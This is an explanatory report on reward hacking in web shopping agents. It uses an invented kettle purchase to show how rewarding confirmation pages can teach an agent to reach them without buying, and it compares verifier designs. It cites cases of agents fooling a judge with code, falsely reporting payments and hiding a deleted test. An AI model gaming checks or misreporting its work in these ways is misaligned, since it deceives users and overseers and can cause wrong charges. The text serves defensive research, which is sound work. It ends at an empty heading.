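# Reward hacking in web agents: confirmation pages without purchases, and checks on downstream signals

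## What a completed purchase is, and how an agent is rewarded for one

A web agent is an AI model that operates websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. Developers train many web agents by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model checks the result, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to good results more common. Buying things online is an obvious use for such an agent, but purchases are awkward to check. The most convenient sign of success is the order confirmation page, which usually accompanies a purchase. If training rewards the page, the agent can learn to produce it without buying anything. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to encourage.

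Suppose a user tells the agent to buy one Hallam K2 kettle (an invented model) for under $40, including delivery, and send it to 14 Mill Lane, Dayton, Ohio. At each step the agent receives the current page as a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, or both, and responds with one action. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a typical set of actions as clicking, typing, choosing from a menu, going to a web address and taking a fresh snapshot. The agent types "Hallam K2" into the search box. The results show the K2 at $34, a copper version at $46 and an older K1. The agent opens the $34 K2, puts one in the basket, goes to the checkout, fills in the address and picks the card on the account. Delivery adds $4. The next page lists the kettle, the address, the card and a total of $38, above a button marked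 "Place order". The agent presses it, a page appears with a thank-you message and an order number, and the agent stops.

An episode is one attempt like this, from the instruction until the agent stops. The agent could have reached the same last page even if it had made a mistake, such as buying the copper kettle, buying two kettles, or leaving an old address in the form.

### How an episode earns a reward

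The agent is trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The algorithm uses only the reward and has no access to the kettle or the user's intention, so what the agent learns depends on how the reward is produced.

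A verifier is the program or model that determines whether an episode succeeded. In training, its verdict becomes the reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure. A verifier can be a few lines of code that search the final page for the words "order received". It can also be a trained or prompted model, called a reward model, such as a language model that takes the last screenshot and outputs yes or no.

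Neither has an easy task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate computers through the screen, explains that "did the agent actually succeed?" is harder to answer than it sounds because episodes are long and a failure may show in only one screenshot out of many. *VeriCUA* (2026) points out that the decisive evidence may also lie outside every screenshot, in a saved file or some other hidden part of the application's state. For the kettle, the hidden part is the shop's order database.

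A verifier's mistakes do more damage in training than in grading. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that if a verifier rewards tasks the agent has not done, or withholds reward for tasks it has, the algorithm will optimise for the mistake. One of the lab's sample questions for a verifier is "Did we actually pay the bill?", which is like asking whether the agent actually bought the kettle.

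Developers rarely train shopping agents in real shops. Amazon AGI Lab trains its agents in "web gyms", controlled imitations of real web workflows, because a half-trained agent on the open web clicks buttons at random, deletes data or buys $5,000 items, and because a live site can change its layout overnight. Verma holds that every agent whose actions have real effects must be trained this way. Shops also restrict agents. Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025), the terms for its British site, require an agent to identify itself in every request and to stay away if Amazon asks. A training shop therefore has invented stock and test cards, and it has no bank or courier unless the developers simulate them.

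### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what someone wants. In the kettle task, the confirmation page is a proxy for the purchase. Verma describes a similar case, in which a verifier checks whether a form went through but not the values in it, so the agent learns to complete any submission rather than the one the user asked for.

The standard formal treatment comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, and they turn this into a property of a pair of reward functions. A policy, written π, is the agent's whole way of behaving: which action it takes in which situation, and with what probability. J(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns. Two reward functions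 are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true goal, this means that switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the real result worse. In an invented example with the kettle, policy π reaches the confirmation page in 72 episodes out of 100 and buys the right kettle in 70 of them. Policy π′ reaches the page in 95 and buys the right kettle in 10. The page reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95 while the true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.10, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

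Leaving something out of a reward does not always make the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no change in which rooms get cleaned raises the proxy while lowering the true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two rooms.

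Such harmless proxies are scarce, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes every possible mixture of behaviours, a proxy that is not constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. By that standard, nearly every imperfect test of a purchase is hackable, including quite good ones. A proxy counts as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that switch. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this reason. For the kettle agent, the practical question is how easily ordinary training gets from π to π′.

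*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, one in which the reward is flawed and one in which the agent exploits gaps in the environment. Rewarding an agent for reaching the confirmation page is a flaw in the reward. If the training shop shows that page to anyone who opens the right address, that is a gap in the environment. Developers fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by fixing the shop. The kettle agent could exploit both at once.

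There is no published report of a shopping agent that was rewarded for confirmation pages and learned to bring up the page without buying. The kettle agent is a worked example, and the reasons to take it seriously come from related findings, some stronger than others. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, reports the finding closest in mechanism. When the benchmark's verifier was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent working on search tasks, not shopping, learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking, which then passed episodes that had failed. Adding a style check stopped this.

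*Shop-R1* (2025) trains models to imitate human shoppers rather than to buy things. It scales the reward so that an agent cannot collect easy points by repeatedly choosing "terminate", the action that ends the session. The case closest to this report's subject involved no training reward. In one test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked "Pay", did not look at the next page, and reported a dialog confirming that the payment was complete. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The evidence is firmer outside shopping. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, cites several reports of reward hacking by frontier models on coding and optimisation tasks.

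### The review page and the confirmation page

People use "confirmation" for two different pages and a couple of emails. The review page lists the items, address and total for the buyer to check before pressing the final button. On the confirmation page, which appears afterwards, the shop tells the buyer that it has received the order. Some shops label the final button "Confirm order", so the word "confirm" appears on the review page before the buyer has ordered anything.

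The *Terms and conditions* of the auction house Bonhams separate the two stages more clearly than most. The customer can check the order and correct errors before submitting it, and an email acknowledging the order follows afterwards. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) uses the same boundary in its standing instructions, which tell the agent to verify that the cart holds only what the user requested before it clicks "Place order", "Pay" or anything equivalent.

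The two pages often look much alike. For the kettle, both may show the product name, the address in Dayton and $38. But they are separated by one click and all the events that make up the purchase.

### From the final button to the delivered kettle

A card purchase is a series of events, and different parties hold the record of each. The table shows a common sequence for a shop that takes payment at checkout.

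| Event | Who records it | When it typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| Final button | The agent's browser | Start of the chain |
| Request to the shop's server | The browser's network log and the shop's server | Within a second |
| Order record | The shop's database | Within seconds, just before or just after the authorisation |
| Card authorisation | The payment processor and the card issuer | Within seconds |
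| Confirmation page | The agent's browser | Seconds after the button |
| Confirmation email | The shop's mail system and the buyer's inbox | Usually within minutes |
| Capture of the payment | The shop and the payment processor | At the checkout, or days later when the goods ship |
| Posted charge | The card issuer | Some days after the order |
| Dispatch | The shop and the carrier | Hours to days after the order |
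| Delivery | The carrier | Days after the order |

Pressing the order button completes a purchase only if the browser then sends the server a request, a message carrying the basket, the address and the payment details, and the server accepts it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test agents on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, across 144 live websites. For each task, a person first completes the workflow and marks the one request that would commit it. When an agent later triggers that request, software in the browser copies it and blocks it before it reaches the server. In a check over all 153 tasks, the block worked in every human run. The benchmark excludes tasks in which no single request commits the action, so the clear boundary between preparing and committing is partly a result of selection. Where that boundary exists, an agent can search, fill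 the basket, type the address and read the review page without having bought anything.

Once the server accepts the request, it adds an order record to the shop's database. The record can exist well before the shop has the money. For example, according to its *Authorize and Capture Guide*, the shop software WooCommerce gives an order the status "On Hold" if the shop will collect the payment later, and adds a note that the bank has authorised the payment.

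Authorisation, the first payment step, moves no money. Increase, which processes payments for card issuers, describes it in *Card payment lifecycle* as a message in which the shop and its bank ask the issuer to hold a sum they intend to collect later. The issuer then shows a pending transaction. For the kettle, $38 of the user's credit becomes unavailable.

Capture is the step in which the shop claims the money, and it must happen before the hold on the buyer's funds expires. According to *Place a hold on a payment method*, from the payment processor Stripe's documentation, a hold for an online card payment usually lasts seven days, after which the bank releases any uncaptured funds and the payment's status changes to cancelled. PayPal reserves funds for up to 29 days but reports the best success rate for captures in the first three days. After capture, the card network passes the transaction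 between the shop's bank and the buyer's. According to the Philadelphia Fed (2013), the process ends when the money moves from the buyer's account to the seller's.

A completed purchase appears to the buyer as a posted charge, which is a card payment entered on the account as final. Capital One says transactions usually post within 72 hours but sometimes take five days, and that a pending amount may change or disappear before then. Chase gives three to five business days for everyday transactions. American Express' *What You Should Know About Pending Transactions* gives two to three, with some taking up to 30 days. Pending and posted charges can be hard to tell apart because, according to Stripe, some card statements do not distinguish them. Shopify's *Payment authorization and capture* says a hold can stay on a customer's statement for up to 30 days after the authorisation, even if the order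 is cancelled.

The confirmation page appears early in a purchase, and it doesn't reliably show whether the buyer has paid. Stripe's *Fulfill orders* describes the usual arrangement. When a buyer finishes paying, Stripe notifies the shop's server directly, waits up to ten seconds for a response, and then sends the buyer's browser to the shop's landing page. Stripe tells shops not to rely on that page to trigger shipping, because buyers "aren't guaranteed to visit that page". For example, someone can pay and then lose the internet connection before it loads. The page can also appear without a successful payment, even in honest trade. With slower methods such as bank debits, the buyer completes the checkout while the payment is still processing, and the payment may fail afterwards.

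Shops also put the later steps in different orders. Shopify, which provides software for many online shops, captures card payments at checkout by default. A shop can instead capture them by hand, when the whole order has shipped, or, on Shopify's most expensive plan, as each package ships. According to Amazon's help page *Authorizations*, the bank reserves the funds when the customer orders, and Amazon charges the customer after shipping. For an order of several items, Amazon may charge the full amount once everything has shipped or five days after the order, whichever comes first. The department store Kohl's charges for each package as it ships. Increase gives a similar example in which two items at $50 and $70 produce one hold of $120 and then two final charges, neither of which matches the order total.

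### When an order becomes a contract

The moment a contract forms could also count as the moment of purchase, and at some shops this happens after the customer receives an order confirmation. Under Amazon's conditions for its British site, an order is an offer to buy, and the confirmation email only acknowledges receiving the offer. Amazon accepts the offer only when it dispatches the product and sends a second email saying so. Until then, the customer can cancel free of charge. An order sent in several packages produces several contracts. Under the terms for Amazon's international store, the order also appears on the customer's "Your Orders" page before Amazon has accepted the offer.

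Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, recounts ordering an iPaq handheld computer from Amazon for £7.32, presumably a pricing mistake. An email confirming the purchase details arrived shortly afterwards, but the next day Amazon cancelled the order and said it had taken no payment. Although the order and the email were genuine, no sale had taken place under Amazon's terms. With other sellers, the contract forms earlier. Under University of Cambridge Museums' *Ticketing Website Terms and Conditions*, the acknowledgement email itself accepts the order and forms the contract.

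"Completed purchase" has no single meaning across shops, so whoever trains an agent has to choose one. Waiting for the contract would make the reward depend on events the agent does not control, such as the shop's stock or a mistake in its price list. *The Art of Building Verifiers* recommends that a verifier score the agent's behaviour and the outcome separately, because an environment can prevent success even when the agent does everything right. If the shop cancels a kettle order the next morning, the agent has done its part, although the user has no kettle. A workable standard for training is that the shop holds a live order record for one Hallam K2, at the right price and to the right address, with an authorised payment. The confirmation page usually appears when all these conditions are met, but it is not one of them.

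### Why designers reward the page

Because the chain is so long, there are good practical reasons to stop checking at the confirmation page. The page appears within seconds of the final click, while the episode is still running, and reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a very large number of episodes. Amazon AGI Lab reports that producing the episodes often already takes most of the time in large training runs. Waiting three more days per episode for a card charge to post would be impractical.

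The confirmation page is also easy to check. A line of code can compare the final address or look for a phrase, and a reward model needs only one screenshot. The page appears in the agent's own browser, where the developers already record everything. They don't need access to the shop's database, a mailbox or a bank account, so the same check works on a shop that somebody else runs. An imitation shop built for training already includes the page, but developers have to simulate emails, charges and parcels separately.

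A confirmation page is weaker evidence of an order when an agent in training reaches it than when a human customer does. Human customers want the goods and have no reason to reach the page without ordering, so there is nearly always an order behind it, and a designer who tested the check on ordinary purchases would find it very accurate. An agent rewarded for reaching the page has a reason to get there without ordering.

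Even an accurate confirmation page can be weak evidence of what the agent bought. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had language models judge saved episodes of web agents, including a laptop purchase. The task named a "Development Laptop (PC)" and the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Given only the saved episode and a note of which button the agent had clicked, the judge marked the correct purchase as wrong. It changed its verdict when the researchers supplied the product page that connects the two names. When asked the stricter question of whether the record supported completion, the judge passed the purchase only after it also had evidence of the configuration, which a confirmation may leave out.

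A designer can fix that weakness by keeping better records of the episode. Showing the confirmation page in the agent's browser creates a harder problem, because the agent's actions determine whether the page appears, and it can appear even if no order was placed.

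## How training on the confirmation page can reward not buying

A confirmation page can appear when no purchase has gone through, or fail to appear when one has. Most of these mismatches are ordinary accidents in online shopping. A few hardly ever affect human customers, because they occur mainly when someone is trying to reach the page itself rather than buy something.

A shortcut is any behaviour that brings up the confirmation page without the requested purchase. A false pass occurs when a verifier passes a failed episode, and a false fail occurs when it fails a successful one. The table shows how a verifier that checks only for a confirmation page would grade outcomes of the kettle task.

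| What happens | Page appears | New order at the shop | Shop gets its money | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order goes as planned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct pass |
| The payment fails after the page loads | Yes | Yes, until the shop cancels it | No | False pass |
| The shop holds the order for review | Yes | Yes, on hold | Not yet | Depends on the review |
| The agent reopens an earlier order's page | Yes | No | No new payment | False pass |
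| Faulty shop logic serves the page | Yes | Sometimes | No, or too little | False pass |
| The agent orders the wrong kettle, or two | Yes | Yes, for the wrong goods | Yes | False pass |
| The page never loads after a paid order | No | Yes | Yes | False fail |

A payment can be refused even when the agent did nothing wrong. Some shops store the order and show the thank-you message before they send the charge to the card issuer. If the issuer refuses, the shop cancels an order that the buyer has already seen confirmed. Many shops also screen new orders for fraud and hold any that look odd until a member of staff releases or cancels them. A held kettle order may have a live record and an authorised payment when the episode ends, but lose both within an hour.

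An agent can reopen an old order's page even if the shop is working correctly. Many shops keep the page available so that customers can look up an order number or print a receipt, and the page for a kettle bought last week looks much like the page for one bought today. In a training shop, the old order may come from a different episode if the developers don't reset the database between attempts.

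A shop with faulty logic sends the confirmation page without first checking that an order exists or that anyone has paid for it. Imitation shops are probably more prone to this than real ones, because nobody loses money when an imitation shop gets it wrong.

In the wrong-item case, the agent places a real order, and the user is charged for and receives the wrong kettle, a copper one. A page check gives the same reward for either kettle, so it gives the agent no reason to read the product name carefully. If the agent has a limited number of steps, the check may even discourage careful reading, because each extra look at the basket uses a step.

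The effect of each of these on training depends on whether the agent's choices change how often it happens. A fraud review catches roughly the same share of orders whatever the agent does, so it adds noise to the reward and teaches the agent little. But the agent almost entirely controls whether it buys a kettle or opens an old confirmation page.

Rewarding the confirmation page also favours ordering twice when the page fails to load after a purchase. Suppose the connection drops just after the shop accepts the order for the kettle. An agent that stops there has bought the kettle but gets a reward of 0. An agent that orders again will probably see the page this time and get a reward of 1, but the user receives two kettles and two charges of $38.

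Shops knew long before AI agents arrived that a confirmation page does not prove payment, as Stripe's advice not to ship goods on the strength of the landing page suggests. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Rui Wang, Shuo Chen and colleagues, 2011) examines shops that hand the payment step to an outside cashier such as PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The order and payment details must match across the shop, the cashier and the buyer's browser. The paper reports serious logic flaws in widely used shop software, in large online stores and in one of the cashier services. A dishonest shopper could pay an arbitrarily low price, or pay for one item and get others free. Such a shopper wants the goods, while the kettle agent earns its reward without any, but the same kind of flaw would help either because the shop treats a step in the browser as proof of payment.

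### A worked example of the drift

Suppose that the kettle agent behaves in one of two ways. When it buys honestly, it reaches the confirmation page in 30% of attempts, because checkouts are difficult and it is still learning, and each of those pages has the right purchase behind it. When it takes a shortcut, it reaches the page in 90% of attempts and never buys anything. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent takes the shortcut, then

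measured success = 0.30(1 − *p*) + 0.90*p* = 0.30 + 0.60*p*

real purchases = 0.30(1 − *p*).

At the start, *p* is 2%. Measured success is 31% and real purchases are 29%, so 94% of confirmation pages correspond to a real purchase. A developer who saw these figures would have good reason to trust the page.

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how *p* changes. In each round, training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e raised to the power of its average reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out in the odds of the shortcut, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each round therefore multiplies the odds by

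exp(0.90) / exp(0.30) = exp(0.60) ≈ 1.82.

The odds of the shortcut start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. They must reach 9, which is 441 times as high, for the shortcut to make up 90% of attempts. This takes just over ten rounds, since ln(441)/0.60 is about 10.1.

| Round | Shortcut's share of attempts | Measured success | Real purchases | Pages with a purchase behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
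| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% | 94% |
| 2 | 6% | 34% | 28% | 83% |
| 4 | 18% | 41% | 24% | 60% |
| 6 | 43% | 56% | 17% | 31% |
| 8 | 71% | 73% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 89% | 84% | 3% | 4% |

When the shortcut reaches 90%, only 3.6% of confirmation pages reflect a purchase. A round in the model doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps. With a smaller step size, the process would take hundreds of rounds instead of ten, but the columns would change in the same way.

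A developer who tracked only measured success would think the agent was steadily learning to shop. Even counting purchases would not make the problem clear in the early rounds. Purchases fall by only 1.3 percentage points between the start and round 2, and telling that fall from chance would take nearly ten thousand episodes from each of the two rounds. Before round 5, the agent is already taking the shortcut in more than a quarter of all attempts, and from then on most confirmation pages appear without a purchase.

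The example keeps the honest rate at 30%, but in a real run the agent would also get better at honest buying while the shortcut spread. The odds depend only on the gap between the two page rates. If the agent could already complete 80% of checkouts honestly, the gap would be 0.10 and the same drift would take about 61 rounds. If it could complete 95%, the shortcut would become less common, but it would take about 78 rounds to fall from an even split back to 2%. An agent that learns the shortcut while it is still bad at honest buying may therefore keep using it long after it has become good, if it gets enough practice at honest buying to become good at all.

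Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the drift but doesn't reverse it. In the same simple model, a penalty with weight β makes the odds of taking the shortcut settle at their starting value multiplied by exp(0.60/β). With β at 0.2, the agent ends up taking the shortcut in about 29% of attempts. The penalty also holds back honest learning, which limits how strong developers can make it.

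### Why accuracy measured before training does not carry over

The page check stays the same throughout the ten rounds, but its accuracy falls as the agent takes the shortcut more often. The false passes are exactly the attempts in which the agent reaches the confirmation page by the shortcut, without buying anything. At the start, these are 1.8% of all attempts, so the check is right 98.2% of the time. When the shortcut makes up 90% of attempts, false passes are 81% of all attempts and the check is right 19% of the time.

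A developer who examined 500 episodes by hand before training would expect to find about 156 confirmation pages, nine of them without a purchase, and could easily mistake those nine for a glitch in the training shop. Testing the check on purchases by human volunteers would probably reveal no such cases.

Both tests would give a fair estimate of the check's accuracy on the behaviour in their samples. Training then uses the check's verdicts to select new behaviour, including behaviour the check wrongly passes. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the agent that produced the test episodes, and it needs to be measured again after a few hundred updates have changed that agent.

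### What has to hold before the drift starts

Training can reinforce the shortcut only if the agent takes it at least occasionally, by accident or otherwise. In the worked example, if the odds of taking it start at zero, they stay at zero, however much reward it would have earned.

Making the shortcut rarer at the start delays its spread less than one might hope. If the agent first takes it once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 50, its share of attempts reaches 90% after 19 rounds instead of ten. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the formula uses averages. Only about one in ten batches of 1,000 attempts would include such a rare shortcut, and training can't reinforce it until it appears.

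Even one successful shortcut can have a large effect on training. Many current methods, including GRPO, which Verma's handbook covers, compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose an agent attempts a difficult checkout eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and earn 0, while the eighth reaches the confirmation page through a shortcut and earns 1. The average reward is 0.125, and only the shortcut scores above it. On that task, the update makes the shortcut more likely and honest buying less likely.

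How readily models find shortcuts has to be tested experimentally, and some evidence suggests that they don't always find them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on coding tasks and tracked the gap between the rewards from an insecure verifier and a secure one. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for hacks. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the models learned the tasks, and no training run that the researchers could afford produced high rates of hacking.

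So a weak check doesn't always spoil an agent. It is hard to say whether the kettle agent would be as slow to find its shortcut. Exploiting a coding verifier can take some ingenuity, but in many shops old orders are only a click or two away, so an agent still clicking around at random will sometimes open one.

Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of language-model agents that use tools, found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder variants. It suggests that the usual training for good behaviour suppresses reward hacking only while honest solutions are still achievable. The benchmark tested only finished models, so it is indirect evidence about drift during training. Still, it is consistent with the worked example, where a harder checkout lowers the honest page rate and widens the gap that drives the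 odds.

In the same benchmark, simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, without reducing task success. For the kettle agent, the equivalent would be a training shop that resets its orders between episodes and shows the confirmation page only for a real, new order. Developers can also add a further check to the reward. In the worked example, a check that failed more than two thirds of shortcut episodes would make honest buying earn more reward than the shortcut.

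### What happened in Gaia2's training runs

The verifier in *Gaia2* was weakest on search tasks, where the agent learned to satisfy it without doing the task. Gaia2's tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendar and shopping. The verifier compares the agent's write actions, the ones that change something, with a list that human annotators prepared, and ignores everything the agent reads. Fields such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

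Many tasks require the agent to get several write actions right. A search task requires only one, the message that gives the user the answer. The verdict then depends heavily on how a language model judges text that the agent wrote.

The agent learned to fill its messages with code. Gaia2 prints an example in which the task is to find the contact with whom the user has the most calendar events. Just before writing the message, the agent reasons sensibly that it has all the events and can now count them. It then begins the message by promising the result, but where the name should be, it writes a long tangle of template code with nested conditions and many closing tags. The judging model passed the message even though it contained no answer. A style check, the same for every task, later stopped the exploit.

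Gaia2's judging model misjudged the text it was given, so a better judge could have caught the problem. A better judge may not help much with the kettle agent, because a verifier that reports a confirmation page is correct when the agent brings one up. The mistake is counting that page as a purchase. Gaia2 gives no figures for how fast the exploit spread, so it supports the direction of the worked example but provides little evidence about the speed.

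In the handbook's chapters on browser agents, Verma warns about rewarding a submitted form without checking its values. The remedy is a verifier that passes an episode only if the agent reached the right page, submitted the right values and left the site in the intended final state. For the kettle, an order form submitted with the copper model, a quantity of two or an old address would then earn no reward.

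The handbook also recommends training on safety preferences before reinforcement learning, arguing that reinforcement learning will otherwise remove a safeguard to raise the completion rate by a few points. All of this is advice, and the chapters report no measured run of the web agent. Verma did see the general pattern in other kinds of runs, including one where the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

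### Honest mistakes, learned shortcuts and false claims

You can't tell from a false pass what caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the agent orders the copper kettle by mistake because the two listings look alike. It completed a purchase but got a detail wrong, and it would probably do the same under a perfect verifier until training corrected it. A page check never corrects the mistake, so it can persist throughout training even though the reward didn't teach it.

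EleutherAI ran into the same difficulty when it measured hacking by the gap between two verifiers. If the insecure verifier had too few tests, it could pass an honest solution with a bug, which would also widen the gap. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from cheating.

A learned shortcut becomes more common because training rewards it. It should be rarer in early versions of the agent than in late ones, and it should fade if the developers stop rewarding it and keep training. An honest mistake has no particular reason to follow that pattern. It takes many episodes to see the difference, because a single log of an agent reopening an old order could show either a learned shortcut or an agent that had lost track of which order was which.

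An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps explain how it reached the confirmation page. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with the task set-up. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the models understood what users wanted, because they showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes and none in the rest, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A kettle agent might reason that an order for a K2 already exists, so the task is done. A reader would then know how the page came up, though perhaps not whether to call it cheating.

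A false claim of success is a false report to the user, and it can accompany a shortcut, a mistake or an ordinary failure. The agent that clicked "Pay" reported a completed payment while the payment form was still on the screen and without having brought up a confirmation page.

Zhang (2026) measured this in real use, though with coding agents rather than web agents. The study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted a failing one and noted the deletion in its reasoning. It then told the user that it had converted the tests, without mentioning the deletion.

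An agent can also learn to make false claims before it earns any reward. Developers usually start by training it to imitate recorded episodes, which contain both the agent's actions and the pages the site returned. Verma warns that if the model is trained to predict the pages as well as the actions, it learns to make up page contents, including confirmation screens, instead of calling the tool and reading the real result. The training error still falls, so developers may not notice the problem. They can prevent it by leaving the pages out when they calculate the error. An agent with this fault might give the user an order number that no shop issued. A verifier that relied on the agent's final message would accept it, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen the habit.

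### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. By December 2026 the benchmark covered 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a score of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

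In an explanation quoted by TechRadar, Gray Swan describes much the same process as the worked example, in which training pays a model whenever a check is satisfied and the model learns to satisfy the check while skipping the work. The company says the cheating rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents get many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would still cheat about eight times in 1,000 chances.

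Cheating rates depend a good deal on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate there, at 11%, but that was well above its 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek were both at 75%, and Grok was at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Neither benchmark's overall score measures how often agents fake purchases.

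For a developer about to train a shopping agent, such rates are mainly a rough guide to the starting share of shortcuts. The 2% in the worked example lies between the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Starting at 0.8% instead would lengthen the drift from about ten rounds to about twelve, and starting at 62.8% would shorten it to fewer than three. Starting with a model that rarely takes the shortcut delays the drift a little, but doesn't prevent it if the shortcut still earns three times as much reward as an honest purchase.

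## Verifiers that look only at the page: addresses, text and screenshots

An agent would earn less reward from the shortcut if the verifier examined the confirmation page more closely. Developers mostly do this by comparing the final web address with an expected one, searching for particular text or page elements, or asking a model to judge screenshots.

The best-known checks on addresses and text come from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark has 812 tasks on imitation websites, including a shop called OneStopShop, and each task has a check. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which adds harder tasks on the same sites, lists the checks as url_match, string_match and program_html.

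### Matching the final address

url_match takes the address in the browser when the agent stops and returns a pass if it matches the target. In one WebArena task the user asks to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, and the check requires the exact address of that filtered list. This works well because getting to the right page is the whole task.

For the kettle, the target might be any address that contains "/checkout/success". If the shop puts the order number in the address, the developer can't require an exact match, because the number doesn't exist until the agent places the order. The check then has to accept every order number, including the one from last week's order. It also passes new orders with the wrong details.

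The final address doesn't show how the agent got there. WebArena's agents have an action that opens any address directly, so an agent in training could learn the success address and go there on its first step. If the shop redirects visitors without a new order to the basket, the address changes and the check correctly fails the episode. But a shop may instead show an empty thank-you page or an error message at the same address, and the check then passes the episode. The check can also fail a real purchase, because some shops display the confirmation without changing the address.

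### Matching text and page elements

string_match examines the agent's written answer. Zhou and colleagues define three versions. exact_match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, must_include requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, and fuzzy_match asks a language model whether the two mean the same. These suit questions such as when the user last bought shampoo. For the kettle they test only what the agent claims. An agent that ends with "Your order has been placed" would pass a search for those words, whatever the browser was showing.

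A developer could instead search the text of the last page, but the agent controls some of that text. If the verifier looks for "order received", the agent can type that phrase into the shop's search box, and many shops will show a page with the message "no results for 'order received'". A gift message typed at the checkout could have the same effect on the review page.

Searching the page for the order's details is better, but loose matching accepts many wrong orders. "Hallam K2" also appears in "Hallam K2 Copper", "Quantity: 1" in "Quantity: 12", and "$38" in "$380". Exact matching on separate page elements prevents these mistakes. Last week's order for the same kettle would still pass, because only its date differs.

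program_html can do considerably more. It has a locator, which retrieves the relevant content, and a comparison with what that content should contain. The locator can be a database query, a request to the website's programming interface, or a line of JavaScript that selects part of a page. In one task the agent has to ask a New York forum whether the user needs a car there. The program finds the address of the latest post, opens it, extracts the text, and checks both the forum and the words.

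After the agent finishes, the program in that example chooses which page to read. For the kettle, it could open the account's order history, follow the newest order and check the product, quantity, total and address. The shop builds that page from its saved orders, so the check reflects the database even though it reads only a page. Zhou and colleagues give placing an order as an example of what a reward function should verify.

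The advantage disappears if the locator only reads an element on the page where the agent stopped, because that is just text matching. Also, if the agent bought nothing, the newest order may be from last week. WebArena can restore its sites to a fixed starting state, so a developer can identify the orders that existed before the episode and exclude them.

### Errors in WebArena's checks

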